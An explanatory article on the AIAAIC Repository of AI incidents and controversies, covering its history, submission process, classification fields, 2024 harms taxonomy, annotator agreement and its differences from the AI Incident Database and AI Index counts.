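# The AIAAIC Repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents

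## What the repository is and how a case gets into it

The AIAAIC Repository is a public record of incidents and controversies involving artificial intelligence, algorithms and automation. The volunteer-run initiative behind it is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Anyone can read the repository as a Google spreadsheet with one row per entry or as a set of web pages with fuller accounts. Most of the content is news of failures and disputes, such as deepfakes, discriminatory scoring systems and lawsuits over training data. Some entries cover a system or dataset in its own right, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for testing face recognition. Both examples come from a description by the data journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine, which appears in beSpacific's undated blog post *AI, Algorithmic,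 and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*.

### Origins

Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, began the collection in June 2019. It was then a private, professional project on the reputational risks of AI, according to its listing in the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a directory kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It later became an open resource. Its users include researchers, teachers, journalists, policymakers and industry experts, according to the same listing.

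Pownall came to the subject from public relations. According to *About Charlie Pownall*, a biography from the bookseller Porchlight Books, he started as a speechwriter and press officer at the European Commission, ran digital work across Asia-Pacific for the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, and founded a consultancy on online reputation. His own short biography, on the newsletter directory Reletter's page *AIAAIC*, also mentions journalism and gives his current role as founder and managing editor.

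This background probably explains much about the repository. Someone who advises companies on their reputation needs to know when a story broke, whom it named and how widely it spread, and AIAAIC's form for new cases still includes those questions.

### What counts as an incident or a controversy

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reproduces AIAAIC's older definition of an incident as a sudden event, or "trigger", that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The definition does not include the word "harm". AIAAIC defines a controversy, which it also calls an issue, more loosely as public criticism of a system or concern about it, which need not be about any single harmful event.

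Most other definitions are based on harm. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection launched in November 2020, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Under the OECD's definition, an event must lead to a harm on a set list, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar list for a "serious incident".

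An event can pass either test and fail the other. If a company withdraws a chatbot after a week of ridicule in the press, its public crisis is enough for the older AIAAIC definition, but it may be hard to name anyone who was hurt. If a hospital's software misreads scans and nobody outside the hospital finds out, that is plainly a harm, but it fails the publicity test. The second difference matters less in practice, because the AI Incident Database also works from public reports and would miss the hospital case too. The main effect of the publicity test is to let in more cases without a clear injury.

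AIAAIC's definition has since moved closer to the others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2025 version that keeps the publicity condition and adds that the event "causes or potentially causes harm". The paper groups it with the broader definitions, which include harm that has not happened. Because "potentially" is easy to satisfy, the ridiculed chatbot might well meet the harm condition.

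The words "algorithmic" and "automation" widen the scope in another way. A points formula that ranks people applying for benefits may involve no machine learning at all, and outsiders often cannot find out whether it does. A record limited to AI would have to settle that question before admitting the case. AIAAIC can take it either way. (The AI Incident Database's list of related collections, *Travaux connexes* in its French version, gives Pownall's project a name with "algorithmic" in it and no "automation", though it is unclear whether that was ever the official title.)

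AIAAIC's scope is much wider than that of *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which collects failures of AI agents, systems that act through software tools on someone's behalf. The registry excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of biased output, and older-style classifiers that decide who is eligible for something. AIAAIC's scope allows all of these.

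Entry AIAAIC1724, on smog from the gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, shows most clearly how far the repository's scope extends. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, argue that recording it as an AI incident is inaccurate because no AI application produced the smog. They make the same complaint about an entry on industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, and they doubt that a copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft fits the OECD's definition.

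The objection is reasonable if the goal is to count system failures, since a gas turbine would pollute the air just as much if the computers next to it were forecasting the weather. But AIAAIC's scope is wider. It describes the contents on the front sheet of its spreadsheet as incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to" these technologies, which easily covers a power supply built for AI. Agarwal and Nene themselves note that AIAAIC stresses broader effects such as environmental damage, lost jobs and misleading marketing.

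The OECD's definition is also less strict than the objection suggests. The text that Sidhu and colleagues quote covers harms that the development or use of an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", including damage to the environment and breaches of intellectual property law. One could argue that the turbines qualify under that wording, and a proven copyright infringement would seem to qualify outright. It is harder to say whether an alleged infringement does.

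### From a report to an entry

The public route into the repository is a Google form, AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, which was still open in November 2025. It has ten fields. Submitters give an email address and their real name, and AIAAIC promises to keep reports in strict confidence. They then supply:

- a brief description of the case
- when it happened or escalated
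- where it began and where it spread
- its actual or potential impact, with the names of the organisations affected
- the name of the technology system
- the organisations that developed, operated or deployed it
- the issue at stake, such as privacy, surveillance or misinformation
- links to coverage of the case

The wording reflects Pownall's earlier career in communications. "Escalated" and "spread" are words a press office would use to track a bad story, and the impact question is about the names of affected organisations, where a reader might expect it to be about the people harmed.

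Of the ten fields, only the system's name is optional. For a case like the turbines, a submitter could name xAI, describe the smog, choose the environment as the issue and leave the system blank, since the smog isn't tied to a particular model.

AIAAIC also tells submitters that it is particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm, and in cases where the "actual or perceived" opacity of a system or its governance seems to have contributed to a controversy or backlash. Other cases can still be submitted. Demonstrable harm is a stricter standard than the definition of an incident, which potential harm is enough to meet. Opacity cases need not involve any harm. For example, a public authority might refuse to explain its scoring software and get angry headlines for it.

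Submitters must provide links, and AIAAIC asks for "high quality, trusted" news, commentary, analysis, research, investigations or audits. A person with first-hand knowledge of a failure that nobody has written about therefore has nothing to enter. Court filings are not on the list, although lawsuits do reach the repository. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of who takes responsibility after AI harms, finds that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database both draw mainly on news and trade media, so their contents depend largely on what journalists choose to cover.

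AIAAIC promises to check every submission against the criteria in the repository's user guide, and Kumar and colleagues describe the curation as manual. Neither the form nor the spreadsheet's front sheet gives the share of entries that start with an outside report rather than an editor's own reading. The form also doesn't mention any independent investigation of the facts. It is safest to take an accepted entry to mean that an editor thought the case fell within scope and the coverage was good enough.

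An accepted case becomes a row in the spreadsheet. Agarwal and Nene list the columns as they stood in 2024: identifier, headline, type of entry, dates, country, sector, deployer, developer, system name, technology, purpose, "media trigger", issues raised, transparency problems, and harms. Several of these, including sector and media trigger, have no counterpart in the submission form, and submitters name developers and deployers in a single answer that has to be split between two columns. Someone at AIAAIC has to fill in or finish these columns, so the labels on an entry are largely editorial judgements.

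The row links to a web page with a longer account. Agarwal and Nene mark AIAAIC as having no field for an incident summary, while Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Fails, What Works?* that each entry has a narrative summary and links to the original sources. The most likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that Agarwal and Nene looked at the spreadsheet's columns and Popchanovska and colleagues looked at whole entries. Anyone who downloads only the spreadsheet therefore gets the labels but misses most of the account of what happened.

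### Who does the work and who may use it

Pownall edits the repository with the help of volunteers. AIAAIC recruits them through a link on the spreadsheet's front sheet, which also has a link for prospective partners. The sheet does not include the number of volunteers or the name of any funder.

The OECD's catalogue describes the repository as independent of government and industry. The OECD does not vet the tools it lists, so this is best taken as AIAAIC's account of itself. Nothing in Pownall's career contradicts it, but testing the claim would require knowing who funds the repository.

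AIAAIC lets people use, copy, adapt and redistribute the data under conditions linked from the front sheet, and it suggests copying the spreadsheet before filtering the entries. In July 2024, however, only Premium members could access "impact data and topic collections", according to a notice on the front sheet, which did not give a price for membership. Agarwal and Nene found the harm columns restricted in the same way, and the repository's web page, as quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, reserved the filter for impacts for Premium members.

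This would have been a small nuisance for most readers, who could still open an entry and read about the case. It was a bigger obstacle for anyone who wanted to count harms by type, because the columns they needed were closed.

It is unclear whether the limit still applied in 2026. In May 2025, *From Incidents to Insights* described the data in both databases as freely accessible, but in a general sentence that does not mention the harm columns. Popchanovska and colleagues list external harms among the attributes of an AIAAIC entry, which shows that the category existed but not who could see it.

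### Size and recent activity

The repository held over 850 examples in 2022. Singer-Vine, writing no earlier than March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, described a spreadsheet of more than 1,000 entries. Agarwal and Nene give the most exact figures, counting 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, or 1,420 in total.

Singer-Vine's total covers everything in the spreadsheet, while the 2024 figures cover only incidents and issues. The identifiers aren't a reliable guide to the number of entries either. The turbine case is number 1724, about 300 higher than the sum of incidents and issues. Entries for systems and datasets, deletions, or cases added after the count might explain part of the gap.

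The only figure for 2026 comes from a passing remark by Popchanovska and colleagues, who write in March that AIAAIC's harms taxonomy, its scheme for sorting harms into types, draws on more than 2,000 real-world incidents. This is hard to reconcile with the taxonomy's publication in 2024, when Agarwal and Nene found about half that many incidents. The figure may instead be the size of the whole repository by 2026. If so, the repository had grown by several hundred entries in about eighteen months, but I would not rely much on that estimate.

 

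Two papers from 2026 are better signs that people were still using the repository. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) uses 342 of its incidents to study security risks in language models, though that selection doesn't indicate how many the repository holds. In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues described AIAAIC's curation in the present tense. Neither paper cites a case that AIAAIC added in 2026, so the pace of new entries remains unknown.

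AIAAIC's weekly newsletter seems to have stopped or paused. In January 2026, Reletter listed issue 61 as the latest and dated it to a year earlier. But the newsletter is a separate product, and a small group of volunteers could easily drop it and keep adding cases to the repository. The submission form was still open about ten months after issue 61.

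## How entries are classified

Most columns in AIAAIC's spreadsheet record what the system was, who ran it, and where and when the incident occurred. The harm columns record the damage, and in 2024 a group of volunteers published a new scheme for classifying it.

### The descriptive fields

These are the columns that Agarwal and Nene found in 2024, apart from the identifier, the headline and the links:

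| Column | What a user can filter for |
|---|---|
| Type | Incidents, issues, systems or datasets |
| Released, Occurred | Years: apparently when the system came out and when the event took place |
| Country | Where a case began or mainly spread |
| Sector | A field such as politics, education or banking |
| Deployer, Developer | The organisation that used the system, or the one that built it |
| System name | Every case about one product |
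| Technology | A technique such as facial recognition |
| Purpose | What the system was for, such as identifying suspects |
| Media trigger | Apparently, what brought the case to public attention |
| Issue | A concern such as privacy or surveillance |
| Transparency | Complaints about secrecy around a system or its governance |
| Harms | Damage to outsiders or to the organisation itself (Premium members only in 2024) |

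Users can combine filters, as in an example in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that sets the year to 2024 and the country to "Global". The results included Adobe's use of a competitor's images to train its Firefly model and an episode in which ChatGPT produced gibberish.

Some cells contain more than one value. In May 2024 the spreadsheet had 905 incidents, according to the same paper. The country was "USA" for 424 of them and "USA; Global" for another 26, which an exact match on "USA" would miss. The sectors are broad. The largest, with 193 incidents, combines media, entertainment, sports and the arts, so newspapers and football clubs are in the same group.

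AIAAIC has changed the spreadsheet's columns over time. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) lists a single column for a system's operator. The later spreadsheet has separate columns for the deployer and the developer, so a user can distinguish, for example, a police force from the company that sold it the software.

Even these factual-looking columns involve judgement. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to independently identify the companies behind incidents from AIAAIC and two other databases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when two coders always agree, was 0.86–0.92 for the provider of a system but only 0.66–0.84 for the deployer. Human editors probably also find the deployer harder to identify, since a news story about a chatbot nearly always names the chatbot but may be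 vague about who was running it.

The biggest omission is a column for who was harmed, which the AI Incident Database has. Agarwal and Nene also found no fields for severity or cause. Some simple questions therefore take a lot of work to answer. Users can't find incidents involving children, for example, by filtering a column of victims. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of such incidents, used its own codebook to classify 1,331 cases, 141 of them from AIAAIC.

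### Why AIAAIC wanted a new harms taxonomy

The 2024 spreadsheet had separate columns for external and internal harms. External harms were individual, societal or environmental. Internal harms were strategic/reputational, operational, financial or legal. This scheme suits a collection that began as a study of reputational risk, but it is crude for most other purposes because a wrongful arrest and a teenager's addiction to an app both count as "individual" harm.

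*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) gives two practical reasons for replacing the old scheme. The repository had become hard to manage under it, and newer technologies such as generative AI and emotion recognition had brought new harms. Pownall is one of the paper's 16 authors.

They also argue that existing taxonomies mostly serve policymakers and developers, neglect the public, and rarely start from what has actually happened to people. To support this, they compare their taxonomy with eight others. Only theirs covers all nine types of harm in the comparison, though the closest of the others lacks only reputational harm. But the nine types are their own, so their taxonomy was bound to cover them all, and the comparison is less convincing than their practical reasons.

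### How the volunteers built it

More than 25 volunteers answered an open call from June 2023 onwards. They met at least once every two weeks and made decisions by "rough consensus", a practice from internet engineering in which a group deals with each objection but doesn't need everyone to agree.

The working group first surveyed about 50 users of the repository by email, asking what they used it for and what it lacked. Some of these users were members of the group itself. The group then reviewed earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, wrote a draft limited to near-term and documented harms, and sent it to experts at universities, campaign groups and news publishers for comment.

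In the main test, members used a purpose-built tool to label the harms in repository entries. They chose some entries at random and others because they were very different from each other. When their labels differed, members discussed and revised the definitions. Nine rounds between February and April 2024 produced over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents.

That is about 26 annotations per incident, though not necessarily from 26 people. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) analyses 816 annotations from four weeks of what seems to be the same exercise. Each annotation records an affected group, a harm, and whether the harm was actual or potential, so a volunteer who saw five harms in one incident could produce five annotations.

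The volunteers also drew on the repository's 1,500 or so incidents and issues when designing the categories, but the 39 used for testing are under 3% of that total, so some categories may have had almost no testing. The data that Vei and colleagues received contained no environmental harms, and nobody had marked the environment as an affected party. Their list of categories also includes both "Emotional & Psychological" and "Psychological", most likely because the group renamed one between rounds.

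### The nine types of harm

Abercrombie and colleagues define a harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automation system. They sort harms into nine types, which they divide into 69 specific harms:

| Harm type | Specific harms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Impersonation or identity theft |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury |
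| Psychological | 11 | Addiction |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation |
| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of livelihood |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Loss of the right to liberty and security |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference |
| Environmental | 8 | Excessive water consumption |

One incident can have any number of harms, including several of the same type. Similar harms can also fall under different types. For example, a system that makes one person ill causes "personal health deterioration", a physical harm. If it makes thousands of people ill, annotators would probably add "damage to public health", a societal harm.

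Annotators tag a harm as actual when public sources explicitly state that it has occurred, and as potential when those sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. The tag therefore depends on coverage, so if someone loses a job over a false accusation and no public source mentions the job loss, annotators can tag the lost income as a potential harm at most.

The definitions don't always fit this rule. "Pollution", for instance, covers "actual or potential" pollution, so "potential" appears in both the category and the tag. The environmental type also includes damage that a technology causes indirectly, so the smog from xAI's gas turbines fits there, whether or not one considers it an AI incident.

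How the old internal harms are now classified is less clear. If a company's chatbot embarrasses the company, the damage is to its own reputation. The company is not obviously a third party to its own product, yet the reputational type covers harm to any organisation.

*Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) argues for keeping the two terms apart, limiting "harm" to damage that has already occurred and using "risk" for negative impacts still to come. It criticizes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review prepared for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, for mistaking AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms for one of hazards, meaning future threats. The taxonomy is indeed about harms, but by the paper's own definition a "potential harm" looks very much like a risk, so anyone who counts the labels without checking the tags will mix harms with risks.

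### Measuring agreement between annotators

For each incident, the annotation tool calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives about 0.

Suppose two annotators decide whether each of ten incidents involves discrimination. Each says yes five times, and they disagree on two incidents, so the observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.2. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 20, ten yes and ten no, are different. That probability is (2 × 10 × 10) / (20 × 19), or about 0.526. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.526, or about 0.62, although the annotators agreed on 80% of the incidents.

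Alpha falls sharply for rare labels. If each annotator says yes only once, and to a different incident, they still agree on eight out of ten. But the bag now has two yes labels and 18 no labels, so the expected disagreement drops to 0.189 and alpha is slightly below zero. This correction matters in a taxonomy with 69 specific harms because most of them are absent from any given incident, so two annotators will easily agree on dozens of absences.

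Abercrombie and colleagues publish no alpha values, saying only that they expect the average to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improves but never reach it. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell whether nine rounds of revision made the labels more consistent. The paper also doesn't explain how the tool scores two annotators who list different numbers of harms, a choice that would affect the result.

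Other projects give a rough idea of how much agreement is achievable. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports an alpha of 0.73 for harm categories, which it describes as acceptable, and 0.67 for how systems failed. Allmendinger and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88–0.90 between their two language models for the type of risk. The two models come from the same company and might make the same mistakes, but the larger one also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents. All these figures are for other codebooks, so they are not evidence about AIAAIC's.

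### One case, coded as an illustration

Abercrombie and colleagues mention wrongful arrests after flawed facial recognition as an example of serious harm, citing an Associated Press report on a Louisiana case. The coding below illustrates how their rules would apply to this example. It is not AIAAIC's own coding, and it assumes only that software matched the wrong person to a crime and police arrested that person.

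| Specific harm | Type | Tag | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the right to liberty and security | Human rights and civil liberties | Actual | The definition includes arbitrary arrest and false imprisonment |
| Loss of confidence or trust | Reputational | Potential | Employers or neighbours may hear of the arrest |
| Financial or earnings loss | Financial and business | Potential | Legal fees and missed work are likely |
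| Anxiety or depression | Psychological | Potential | Distress is likely after a wrongful arrest |

Careful annotators would probably agree on the top row, but they could follow the rules and still disagree about discrimination. For example, the arrested person might be Black, and the news story might mention tests in which such software misidentified Black people more often. One annotator could mark discrimination as potential because the story suggests it, while another could leave it out because nothing shows that race affected this match.

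Violations of the right to due process are similarly hard to classify. The taxonomy defines this right as fair, efficient and effective treatment by the justice system. An arrest based on a software match alone seems to violate it, but if the police release the person quickly, an annotator could argue that the safeguards worked. Financial loss is easier to classify, because it counts as actual once a report mentions a lawyer's bill.

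Annotators also have to choose a label for who was affected. The options in the data that Vei and colleagues used include "users", "subjects" and "vulnerable groups". "Users" and "vulnerable groups" have the highest counts, while "subjects" hardly appears. When police use software to search for someone's face, the police are the users, and "subject" seems the obvious label for the person searched for. The label may be rare because few of the incidents involved people in this position, or because annotators put them in one of the more familiar groups.

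Better definitions would settle some of these disagreements. Editors at the AI Incident Database, using a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were likewise able to reduce the variation between annotators but not remove it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) attributes the remaining variation partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

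### Known weaknesses and later use

Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy. They also say that it took hundreds of hours of volunteer labour, which may not be sustainable. To address both problems, they propose opening annotation to the public as a citizen science project, using the same tool. More volunteers would spread the work, but newcomers who had not taken part in the months of discussion would probably disagree more often.

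They also warn that sorting harms into categories can oversimplify them, and that a familiar label can make a terrible event seem ordinary. Classifying harms doesn't necessarily reduce them, either. They promise to keep revising the taxonomy and suggest extending it to causes and risks. Because the categories describe harms rather than technologies, they should still apply if the way AI systems work changes.

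Sidhu and colleagues point out, however, that frequently changing the categories makes it harder to compare incidents over time. If AIAAIC splits a category in two, users can't compare counts from before and after the split unless someone relabels the older entries.

The taxonomy has gone through several versions. Vei and colleagues refer to version 1.7 without dating it, and their annotations predate the 2024 paper, so it is unclear how much has changed since publication.

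AIAAIC does not seem to have applied the taxonomy to the whole repository. In the 2024 paper, assigning its categories to existing entries was still a plan. Agarwal and Nene found the old external and internal columns in use around September of that year, and Popchanovska and colleagues still listed external harms as an attribute of entries in March 2026. In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues mentioned harm as one of the things AIAAIC codes, but did not specify the scheme. That month, Allmendinger and colleagues recoded AIAAIC's records using risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, though they would have needed a common scheme for their three databases even if AIAAIC had applied the taxonomy. Anyone who wants to count the repository's cases by the nine harm types will probably have to do the labelling themselves.

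## How it compares and overlaps with the AI Incident Database

*From Incidents to Insights* singles out the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database (AIID) as prominent, actively maintained collections of AI failures. Both rely on public reports and accept submissions from anyone. They differ in what they include and how they count it, which matters when someone uses them to measure a trend.

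### How the AIID began

Sean McGregor launched the AIID in November 2020, about a year and a half after Pownall began his collection. The Partnership on AI sponsored it. Technology companies fund this nonprofit and share its board with civil society groups.

McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, took aviation and computer security as models. Aviation has long kept shared databases of accidents and near-accidents, and McGregor partly credits them for the safety of flying, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Computer security has the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that others can refer to it without confusion and add information such as a severity score.

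In the paper, McGregor called earlier lists of AI failures, including Pownall's, "admirable efforts" but thought they were of little use to people building products. They would have to page through links to find problems with similar technology. The lists also reflected individual viewpoints, were far from comprehensive, and had no permanent identifiers or full-text search.

Some of this is out of date, since AIAAIC's entries now have identifiers and filters. The complaint about individual viewpoints also applies to the AIID to some extent. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's 657 incidents by May 2024. Pownall was an early contributor to the AIID, and McGregor thanks him in the AIID paper for collecting incidents.

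### Incidents and issues

The AIID's definition requires an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, turn it into five questions for editors:

- Is there a specific event?
- Is there an identifiable AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Is there actual harm, or a credible near-harm?
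- Is the evidence adequate?

To judge cause, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event counts as a near-harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near-harm, but if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, it usually isn't.

AIAAIC's older definition emphasizes a public crisis and has no test of cause like the AIID's. The smog from xAI's turbines would almost certainly fail the AIID's test, because an AI company's involvement is not enough.

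Both databases also have "issues", but AIAAIC uses the word for public criticism of a system or concern about it, while AIID uses it for an alleged harm or near-harm that has yet to occur or come to light. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the AIID category because reports that didn't describe a harmful event had piled up in the review queue. One of its examples is research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. An AIAAIC issue may be about a system that people have been using and complaining about for years.

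### Reports and records

In the AIID, a "report" is a single source document, and an "incident ID" groups all the reports about one event. McGregor's example is incident 3, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8, which had 18 reports. When a lawsuit or recall follows an incident, editors normally add it to the existing record.

The database also has "variants", which are new events that involve the same system as an existing incident and have a similar cause and harm. McGregor and colleagues added this category because they expected generative AI to produce very many incidents.

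AIAAIC has one row per entry, but its columns don't determine whether a later lawsuit gets its own row. AIID editors also have some discretion over what counts as a separate incident. For example, they may record a disinformation campaign as one incident and a notable event within it as another.

The rules on sources also differ. For the first report on an incident, AIID editors prefer a primary document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, and next independent reporting. They can accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. AIAAIC's submission form doesn't list court filings, so a harm that appears only in court records is easier to add to the AIID.

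The AIID also stores the text of each report, while AIAAIC links to its sources, so the AIID's evidence is easier to check after a web page disappears. Atherton and McGregor stress that including a report in the database is not a ruling on whether its allegations are true.

### Fields, taxonomies and access

Two published comparisons give opposite impressions of which database has more fields. In 2022, Turri and Dzombak listed nine fields for AIAAIC and far more for the AIID, including the system's level of autonomy, lives lost, financial cost and the severity of harm. In 2024, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found 12 fields that only AIAAIC had, including country and sector, and one that only the AIID had, for the people harmed. The six shared fields were identifier, title, description, date, deployer and developer.

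Turri and Dzombak probably counted the fields of an optional taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Only some of the database's incidents are labeled under such taxonomies. CSET's later harm taxonomy separates tangible from intangible harms, and harms that have occurred from those that may occur. By September 2024 it covered 214 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. That is less than a third of the AIID's total four months earlier.

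The 2026 guide matches the 2024 comparison more closely. Its core fields are the title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties and implicated systems, plus an optional editor's note. The systems field roughly matches AIAAIC's columns for system name and technology, so the two databases now have a little more in common. The guide still lists no core field for country, sector or severity.

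Turri and Dzombak also complained that incident databases recorded too little about responses to harm. AIID editors can now attach responses such as recalls, refunds and fines.

AIAAIC is easier to search by country or sector, and the AIID by who was harmed.

The AIID lets outside groups add their own taxonomies without agreeing on a single scheme. For example, Kumar and colleagues note that the MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels AIID records by cause and type of risk. AIAAIC has instead developed its own scheme of nine harm types. The AIID's approach avoids arguments over whose categories are best, but any one scheme may cover only some of the incidents.

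The AIID is also easier to download in full. In 2024 it published weekly snapshots in three formats, while AIAAIC offered a Google spreadsheet with the harm columns closed to most users. Neither had an API. *From Incidents to Insights* uses only the AIID because its data is the best structured for analysis, but treats the core data as representative of both databases.

### How much the two overlap

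There seems to be no published count of the events that appear in both databases. *AI for All* (Shams, Zowghi and Bano, 2024) examined 551 incidents from the AIID and 575 from AIAAIC for problems of diversity and inclusion. These 1,126 records cover fewer separate events if any event appears twice.

The two databases almost certainly share some incidents. In May 2024 the AIID listed AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 incidents, which are presumably also in AIAAIC's own repository.

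To find the rest, a researcher would have to match headlines, dates and company names by hand. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues described plans for a common identifier and for sharing data between databases. But the core fields of the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2026 include no AIAAIC number, and AIAAIC's columns in 2024 had no AIID number. The AIID lists Pownall's collection as related work but doesn't link individual records.

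A deepfake video from March 2022, which appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his army to surrender, is an example that fits both databases. AIAAIC has an entry for it, and it should easily meet the AIID's criteria, since someone used AI to deceive the public during a war.

Many other AIAAIC entries are harder to classify. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* lists six from 2024 and questions whether the three about Adobe, YouTube and scientific journals count as AI incidents under other definitions. The table applies the AIID's 2026 rules to all six. Its classifications are illustrative and based on the headlines, and the AIID's editors may have decided differently.

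| AIAAIC entry | Probable result under AIID rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe trained its Firefly model on a competitor's images | Not an incident | Collecting training data is not enough |
| OpenAI scraped YouTube to train GPT-4 | Not an incident | Same reason |
| Leonardo AI generated non-consensual pornographic images of celebrities | Incident, if someone circulated the images | Harm to identifiable people |
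| Scientific journals published papers with AI-generated introductions | Probably not an incident | No clear harm |
| Microsoft Copilot generated fake comments by Vladimir Putin | Issue or product error | No sign that anyone relied on them |
| ChatGPT produced gibberish | Outside scope | An ordinary malfunction |

Only one of the six is a strong candidate for both databases. All six come from one narrow search, though, so the true overlap could be much higher.

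The same study counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC and 657 in the AIID on 5 May 2024. Adding the two totals would count an unknown number of events twice. AIAAIC's larger total doesn't show that it covers harm better, because it accepts cases that the AIID would reject, and the AIID could still include harms that AIAAIC missed.

### The AI Index changes its source

The AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI, has used both databases, so readers who treat them as interchangeable can misread changes between editions. The 2023 edition used AIAAIC data, and *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) reported 26 times as many incidents and controversies in 2021 as in 2012. The next three editions used the AIID.

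| Edition | Source | Year counted | Count | Comparison with an earlier year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIAAIC | 2021 | 260 | 26 times 2012, which implies about 10 that year |
| 2024 | AIID | 2023 | 123 | Up 32.3%, which implies 93 in 2022 |
| 2025 | AIID | 2024 | 233 | Up 56.4%, which implies 149 in 2023 |
| 2026 | AIID | 2025 | 362 | Up from 233, or about 55% |

These chapters don't allow a full year-by-year comparison because Ngo's chart gives a number only for 2021. AIAAIC had 260 cases that year, while the AIID had fewer than 100, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter from Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index. The AIID's own count rose between 2021 and 2023, but joining the two series without noticing the change of source would make incidents appear to fall by more than half over that period.

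The 26-fold increase should also be read with some caution. Pownall started collecting in 2019, so AIAAIC must have added every case from 2012 more than six years later, when many would have been hard to find. Ngo acknowledges that older incidents may be underreported. The yearly count stops at 2021 because AIAAIC takes a long time to vet new cases.

The AIID has a similar problem with recent years. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023, but the growth rate in the later chapter of the same title (Reuel, 2025) implies 149 for that year. The later chapter has a footnote warning that totals for past years keep changing, most likely because editors continue to add older cases.

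These revisions distort the growth rates. The 56.4% rise for 2024 compares that year's first published count with a 2023 count that had already been revised upward. Comparing the first counts for both years, 123 and 233, gives a rise of 89%. The 55% rise for 2025 apparently compares two first counts, since its 2024 figure of 233 is the same as in the 2025 edition. Measured by first counts, growth slowed from 89% to 55%, whereas the published percentages make it look almost constant.

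The 2024 chapter gives no reason for the change of source where it presents the figures, and it mentions AIAAIC only in a footnote, as another database of AI incidents. The 2026 chapter says the AI Index continues to use the AIID because of its "reliability and stable incident records", but this may or may not have been why the Index chose it two years earlier.

The change has also left an Our World in Data chart that readers could easily mistake for a count of AIAAIC's cases. *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) plots AIID data from the AI Index, at least in the version archived in March 2026. But "controversies" is AIAAIC's term, and the AIID counts a controversy as an incident only if there is an alleged harm or near-harm. The chart's description also mentions the Zelenskyy deepfake and the monitoring of prisoners' calls in the United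 States, both of which Ngo's chapter had highlighted from AIAAIC.

The 2026 AI Index also uses a third source, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects cases automatically from news in several languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID had for the whole of 2025. The monitor has a separate category for hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring (2026)* explains. This is closer to what the AIID calls an issue than to what AIAAIC calls one. Stanford HAI considers the AIID's manually edited records higher in quality, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media. The monitor's multilingual search may partly correct that skew, but its monthly totals, like the AIID's, are not comparable with AIAAIC's.

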